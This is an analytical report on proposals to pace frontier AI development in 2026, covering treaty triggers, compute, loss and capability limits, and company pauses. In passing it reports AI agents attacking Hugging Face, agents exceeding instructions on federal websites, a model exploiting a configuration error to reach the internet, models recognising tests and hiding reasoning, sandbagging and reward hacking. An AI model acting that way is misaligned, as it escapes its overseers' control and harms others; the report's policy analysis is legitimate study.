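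Such incidents should make the parties more willing to agree, because a system that nobody controls endangers its owner's rivals too. But each party may believe that its own oversight is better than its rivals'. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates the effect with a country that thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to rush, it will rush too, because 50% is better than 60%. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. So an incident at a rival's laboratory could persuade a country to seek an agreement, or to try harder to build superintelligence first.

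Evidence of capability is even more ambiguous. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that proved very good at finding software flaws, showed that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A government could conclude that it should restrain such tools, or that it should have the best ones, much as the Americans sped up their space program after the launch of Sputnik. A failure of oversight is a clearer argument for restraint, because a weapon is worth less to an owner who can't control it.

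### Triggers and safeguards that nobody can measure

Many proposed agreements rely on a trigger, a measurable condition that obliges the parties to slow, stop or add safeguards once it is met. Suppose two countries agree to stop when a model reaches a 40-hour time horizon, and the confidence interval for a new model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, as it did for the Claude model in March. The countries could disagree in good faith about whether the model had reached the limit.

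A trigger can also depend on oversight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Pachocki in which companies would not pass a capability limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. Someone would have to show that a company had reached the milestone, which is difficult if models can recognise tests and reason without leaving a trace.

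If nobody can show that a safeguard works, a temporary halt has no clear way to end, and governments may refuse to join it. Carlsmith thinks this problem is much worse between countries than within one. A national regulator can inspect a company's secrets and approve its next model without revealing them to competitors. An international body would probably include Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect its secrets to leak to the other. Freely sharing the secrets would solve this, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms. Anthropic's redactions suggest how hard this would be, since METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic had chosen to let in.

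Weak oversight can also cancel the benefit of shared fear. In the repeated version of the worked example, raising the added danger x from 0 to 1 makes restraint easier to sustain. But if poor evaluation also increases detection time from one period to three, restraint becomes harder to sustain than it was before the danger rose.

### How far capability moves during a negotiation

If task length doubles every d months, then over a negotiation of T months it grows by a factor of

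2^(T/d)

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months, and reports that the November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. At that rate, the length of task that models can do would grow about 23-fold during an 18-month negotiation. If the best model could do a 16-hour task when talks began, the best model when they ended could do a task of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

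| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (roughly the 2019–2025 average) | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months (METR's plot) | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 105 days (slightly faster) | 3.3-fold | 37-fold | about 1,400-fold |

Small errors in the doubling time change the 18-month figure considerably. The 10% range that ErnestScribbler found would put it anywhere from 17-fold to 32-fold. A 23-fold rise in task length also does not mean 23 times as much danger, because METR's measure mainly covers tasks with a checkable answer, and models do worse at tasks that require judgement.

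A limit that seemed strict when talks opened could be obsolete by the time anyone signed it. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing first on who measures capability and how the limits will change, or by freezing some kinds of development while they talk. But each side would have to trust the other to keep the freeze.

Forecasts of automated research suggest that there may be even less time to negotiate. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Before the assessment, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. An 18-month negotiation that began in December 2026 would end in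 June 2028, after the predicted arrival of these systems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But METR's estimate of the present speed-up covers a wide range, so any date is uncertain.

### Slowing capability while oversight improves

Carlsmith divides the problem of developing AI safely into three abilities. Safety progress is the ability to make more capable systems safe, risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it. Restraint achieves little unless the other two improve in the time it provides. Carlsmith therefore favours checks at each new level of capability over a single long pause, and disagrees with campaigners who want to abandon technical safety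 work to focus on a ban.

If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Carlsmith assumes that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, that humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, and that safe superintelligence would end both risks. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much one values humanity's future relative to people alive today. Reductions of that size seem achievable each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Waiting for near-certain proof of safety could therefore do more harm than good.

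In practice, restraint might not hold for that long. Limits on chips are much easier to check than limits on research, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months. If the leader paused, a developer that cheated with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, to catch up. If AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, the cheater would need only 13 months. But a pause should also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous development for a few years, but worries that strict enforcement would concentrate power, or that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states.

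AI systems could improve these odds by doing safety research, monitoring other AI systems and helping inspectors check computing facilities. They might even evaluate a rival's model without revealing its secrets to people. So far, they seem better at carrying out checks than at deciding what to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Checking actions against a list of forbidden ones is closer to what they do well. But both parties would have to trust the AI system doing the checking, and politicians would still have to decide whether to slow down.

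### Whether agreement has to wait for alarming evidence

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly how, so laws written then might have imposed pointless costs and missed the real risks. Anthropic campaigned for transparency rules instead. Amodei now considers the evidence "undeniable" and wants mandatory testing, with government power to block unsafe models, but would save more drastic measures for when AI threatens humanity as a whole. Acting too early can also do political damage. Carlsmith warns that a badly designed slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

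The case against waiting is that governments react slowly. Amodei worries that their first steps are at least a year behind the technology, and if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The evidence might also get worse as the danger grows, because a model that recognises tests and hides its reasoning would give less warning. The summer's incidents weaken the most pessimistic version of this argument, since they were alarming but fell far short of catastrophe. However, they don't show that a smaller failure will precede every serious one.

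Governments and companies can prepare to slow down without yet deciding to do it, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, calls for much the same thing. Some signatories have doubts about actually slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, The Decoder reports. Preparing early seems the most defensible position, because agreeing on measurements and inspections takes time and requires giving up far less than a pause would. But it requires governments to work on an agreement before they have the evidence that would make it popular.

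AISI's own incident is the clearest case of an incident changing behaviour. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It announced that it was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

It's harder to tell whether incidents changed the minds of governments and company leaders. Amodei saw policymakers becoming more open to action after Claude Mythos Preview, which mainly demonstrated capability. The US government restricted or delayed two models in the summer, and in September the four largest laboratories supported a slower pace. The timing suggests incidents may have helped, but Amodei's main reason for supporting a slower pace in September was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and Anthropic had wanted stronger rules before the summer. Stated positions have also changed more than behaviour.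 OpenAI has released several stronger models since the Hugging Face breach, and its pretraining loss has continued to fall.

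## What an agreement would limit, and how the limit is measured

Negotiators have to cap something they can count, because they can't cap danger directly. Most proposals use one of five quantities, which differ partly in when they become known. The timing matters because a rule that applies only after training can't prevent a dangerous model from being created, and someone could then steal it or use it in secret.

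| Quantity | Measure | Who can measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations needed to train one model | The developer, the data centre's owner or an inspector | Before training |
| Dangerous capabilities | Success at harmful tasks | The developer, or a testing body with access to the model | Mostly after training |
| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | Anyone who can see the probabilities the model assigns, usually only the developer | During training |
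| Automated AI research | How much AI speeds up research, or which models do the research | The developer or an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's | Months later for speed, at once for which models |
| Chips for research | Share of computing power that goes to research | The developer, an embedded evaluator or the data centre's owner | Continuously |

### Training compute

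A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and some draft treaties would ban runs above a set size. Developers plan large runs well in advance, and anyone who knows the number of chips and days can estimate the total. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 29,000 chips need about 100 days to reach 10²⁶. An inspector can make this estimate without learning anything about the model's design.

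A fixed threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, then two years from now a developer can stay under 10²⁶ FLOP and build what would take 8 × 10²⁶ today. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress. They trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a halving every 13 months. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the threshold in Biden's order, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

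Frontier models may already fall below that threshold. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP include some that advanced the frontier.

Developers can also deliberately keep the count low. They can train a large model, use its outputs to teach a smaller one, and report only the operations used to train the smaller one. Or they can use more computing power to generate training data or to let the finished model reason for longer. An agreement could count all of this computation, but inspectors would then need to know what each chip was doing, and the rule would be much less simple.

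### Tests of dangerous capabilities

An agreement could instead limit what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate a key sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

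Such a promise is an if-then commitment, which requires the developer to add safeguards or stop if a model shows a certain capability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments of this general kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The funder Open Philanthropy points out that people with very different expectations about AI can support if-then commitments, because the requirement to add safeguards or stop applies only if the capability appears. It also warns that the commitments depend on accurate tests.

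A capability threshold stays just as strict when algorithms improve, because a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is dangerous however little computing power it took to train. But the tests used to measure capability become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. A limit based on MMLU scores would therefore no longer distinguish between strong models.

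One remedy is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so harder tests can replace easy ones without restarting the scale. Anthropic has its own version, which adds hundreds of mostly private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*). If an agreement used an index like this, a neutral body would have to run it.

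A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests, which is called sandbagging. The forecasting group AI Futures considers this detectable in its set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. Auditors could give the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Both checks require much more access than running a test from outside.

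### What loss and perplexity measure

A model's pretraining loss on a text of n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^loss

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The loss is (1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53, and the perplexity is 4.6. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 4.6 equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words 0.25, 0.8 and 0.2 would have a loss of 1.07 and a perplexity of 2.9.

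OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns here convert these figures into perplexity and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of correct token |
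|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The models differ greatly in ability, although the differences between these numbers look small. Going from 0.76 to the range in the last row would take five or six months at the rate METR calculated for the period since February 2026, and would have taken around three years at the earlier rate.

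### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on 22 November, when many researchers were already alarmed. METR had recently published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and news broke on 20 November that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

Pachocki argues that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Later training mostly makes use of intelligence the model already has. Loss would therefore track general ability even if AI systems were doing most of the research.

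*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes both parts of the proposal at length. Before anyone used a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the arguments for their safety. They would also adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects those monitors to get worse as loss falls.

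Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, widened the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might need a limit, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

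The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A limit "relative to people" is also hard to express as a loss, because no loss value corresponds to human ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

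### What a cap on loss would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss useful for research because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

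| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

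Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If frontier developers' models behave the same way, a cap on loss would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the developers of these 19 models were free to improve pretraining, whereas developers under a cap would put more effort into everything else.

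That shift is another of Kaplan's objections. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get the reward by means its developers didn't intend, so a cap on pretraining might slow the safer part of development and speed up the riskier part. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic also worries companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

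Kaplan also argues that companies could cheat very easily by training a model in a way that raises its loss without changing its abilities. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is closer to OpenAI's position than some headlines suggested, since Pachocki also called for "other measurements". Loss has advantages over training compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It seems most useful as an early warning that a model needs closer testing. A limit on loss alone would leave too much of AI progress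 unrestricted.

### Why companies' losses can't be compared

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

The same model would have a lower loss on one company's codebase than on another's if the first contained more repetitive code, which is easier to predict. The loss also depends on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, and 0.75 if the other's splits it into 1,200. On OpenAI's scale, that looks like the difference between GPT-4 and the model that transformed mathematics. Davidmanheim believes that a common limit per token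 would be unfair because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would appear closer to the limit.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the second problem. An independent body could address the first by keeping a secret collection of text written after the models' training data ends. Ivanov did something similar with open-weight models and found that the main result was much the same whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. But the body would need access to the raw models that companies guard most closely, and would have to replace the text regularly so that nobody could train on it.

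### Speed limits on automated AI research

If the main fear is AI that improves itself, it may make more sense to limit automated AI research directly. But measuring its speed is slow and imprecise. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and drew on performance data, records of training compute and staffing, surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If an agreement had capped acceleration at 1.5 times, Anthropic could have used these results to argue that it had complied, and its critics could have used them to argue that it hadn't. The measurement will also get harder once people stop working without AI, because nobody will know how fast they would be without it.

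AI Futures suggests a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. An auditor would need to know each model's age and whether it was doing AI research, but would not need to measure how much it helped.

The rule gets stricter when progress is faster. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can do tasks about 40% as long as the newest model can. If it doubles every four months, the figure is about 20%. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, since they'd expect it to hold companies back only slightly. The rule would also mean the public could use new models before companies used them for research, and it would delay the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training.

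Companies might get around the rule by labelling research as ordinary software work or as safety testing. AI Futures would ideally exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made cheating too easy.

### Dividing up the chips

An agreement could instead limit how much computing power companies devote to research. In AI Futures' main example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would keep earning money from its existing models.

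Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, because much work does both. AI Futures would therefore require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% reserved for safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefits with every rival. But companies might then keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. AI Futures would start with a minimum of about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share later.

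A developer could also cheat through its customers, either by paying an outside firm to run its models and send back the results as training data, or by training on customers' conversations. AI Futures would ban both. Embedded evaluators would have to check compliance, but so far they haven't had enough access. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety research.

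A percentage limit also becomes looser over time in two ways. Better algorithms let a company do more with the same 5%, and if the company triples its chips, 5% becomes as much computing power as 15% was before. A limit on the absolute number of chips would avoid the second problem but would be harder to agree on internationally, because equal numbers would remove the American advantage that equal percentages would preserve.

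### Four ways to pace the frontier

These ideas fit into a sequence of four options that AI Futures proposes for the United States, from easiest to hardest to carry out.

1. A temporary pause. Companies could use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve models.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which the government would adjust as it measured capabilities.
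3. A rule that only older models may do AI research. AI Futures would choose either this or the second option.
4. A maximum level of risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes a catastrophe in a given period.

AI Futures thinks the fourth option, a limit on risk, would be best if governments did it well. A fixed share of computing power gives most of the extra time early on, while AI is relatively weak. Time is probably worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to choose safer designs or withdraw a model that misbehaved, and let them move quickly when they could show that doing so was safe.

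A limit based on risk would be hard to apply. In an example from AI Futures, the government allows each company an average risk of losing control of AI of 1% a month. If three companies ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of losing control would be about 42%. The group calls this level "enormously high", but in its example a race at full speed would carry a 75% risk. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can base such a figure on long experience with aircraft, while assessors of AI would rely heavily on judgement. Companies could therefore lobby the assessors, and governments could use the assessments to punish a company they dislike. Limits on shares of computing power are cruder but harder to abuse, because they apply equally to everyone.

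The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than their AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strict pacing earlier, but all favour trying moderate limits immediately.

### Fixed limits and limits that lift

A fixed limit, such as a FLOP cap in a treaty, is the easiest kind to understand and check. But it gives nobody a reason to improve oversight, because it stays the same however good oversight becomes. If a limit lifts once developers have shown adequate safeguards, every company that wants to go further has a reason to work on monitoring. If it lifts for all of them together, they also have a reason to share what they learn.

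If-then commitments and OpenAI's common limits both depend on safeguards, but they place the burden of proof differently. Under an if-then commitment, development continues until a test reveals a danger, whereas a common limit stops development at an agreed point until someone shows that people can monitor development beyond it. If the tests are unreliable, an if-then commitment lets a dangerous model through, while a common limit may hold back a safe one. A common limit is the more cautious choice now that models can often recognise tests, but it could become an indefinite halt if researchers never reach the monitoring milestone. Companies would then press for an easier milestone, and each government would suspect that the other's experts had approved one too readily.

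As a middle course, the parties could revise a compute threshold on a schedule, tightening it every six months to account for better algorithms and relaxing it only if both agreed that a safeguard worked. AI Futures expects that the United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors than the US government would alone, but thinks an international agreement could last much longer, perhaps decades, which would leave time to develop better measures. A first agreement between the two countries would therefore probably have to rely on a crude quantity that both can count, such as chips or training compute, and set a date for replacing it.

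## Coordination among companies

A company can slow down without a treaty. It can stop by itself, promise to stop under certain conditions, or agree with its rivals to stop together. But it can usually withdraw a promise it made alone, and American competition law may forbid an agreement with rivals.

### Earlier promises

OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details for later, so it would judge how careful its rival was and how close to success, and it would have a strong commercial reason to decide that the rival didn't qualify.

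The 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 included one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments contained no penalty for companies that broke their promises.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Under its new policy, it promised a delay only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the worked example of a race, a side that restrains itself alone usually gets the worst result, so a company is likely to abandon a promise like Anthropic's when competition is close.

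Companies could avoid this problem by stopping together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. They resume when they have analysed the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

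The paper describes four versions of this scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure makes developers comply. In another, the developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In a third, one auditor tests all their models, and they all pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The main steps companies took in 2026 were all voluntary. Some were actions or promises, and others were requests for someone else to act.

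| Date | Step | What companies did or promised | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Pacing the Frontier statement | Nothing | US support for an international effort to make pacing possible |
| September | Amodei's three-step plan | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Shared standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| 25 September to 23 October | OpenAI's pause | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | Nothing |
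| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies promised internal controls and audits | Nothing firm, though laws might follow |
| November | Amodei's legislative principles | Anthropic began to follow some of them voluntarily | A federal law with five elements |

### The employees' statement

The signatories of the Pacing the Frontier statement say the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want Washington to back international work on technical methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want to be able to slow down later,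 with a third party's support.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from 28 July, the day the statement appeared, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By the next day the total had passed 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so the statement has support from people who can influence their companies' decisions, but none of them signed on a company's behalf.

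John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because such a statement can help establish common knowledge, even though it isn't binding. People at each company would know that people at the others are worried too, and know that the others know it. Jeff Klingner of Google made the same point about China. In an assurance game, this kind of knowledge can make each side think its rival is more likely to hold back. But signing requires little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence than a company giving something up.

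Seventy signatories added comments, and they disagree on many points. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, calls pacing "heavy-handed" and warns that arbitrary thresholds could stifle innovation without capturing the real risks. Lauren Deason, also of Meta, wants much more clarity about what pacing means.

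Other commenters worry about who would hold power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture (when companies shape rules to suit themselves) and is wary of what governments might do with AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into too few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced systems into private use. These commenters all signed the statement despite their reservations. Employees who opposed it had no place on the page to say so, so the comments can't show how common opposition was.

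### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down now. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models back then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous AI. Today's models do show the relevant problems, and Amodei believes that one or two extra years of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

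Amodei's main reasons were the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

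Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm this. His plan has three steps. The first is admitting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic can do by itself. The second, a shared limit on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", needs other companies to agree and probably needs help from governments. The third, coordination with China, is up to governments. Amodei doesn't insist on taking the steps in order.

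Amodei moved from voluntary coordination towards law in the November essay, which proposes five elements for federal legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

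Amodei adds that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard that individual states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Without these conditions, a weak federal law could leave companies less accountable than before, by overriding stricter state laws or giving companies a defence in court. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both conditions.

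Amodei also thinks a company can improve its rivals' behaviour without any agreement, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, Amodei says, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This kind of pressure could spread evaluations or better security, which cost little compared with the value of good researchers. It is much less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that slows down loses ground to every rival that doesn't follow.

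Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards far too low.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped training twice. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach in July had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

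The second pause began on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI later gave a different explanation, saying that it paused after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September. Both accounts may be true, since the disclosures could have affected when OpenAI paused or when it announced the pause.

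OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. Reuters reported that on 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, OpenAI announced it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access for the models.

The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice, which many people had doubted. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Four weeks is between a tenth and a third of the estimated American lead over China, and probably matters more against Anthropic and Google, which are much closer to OpenAI. But the pause covered only training, and in the middle of it, on 29 September, OpenAI presented many new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant.

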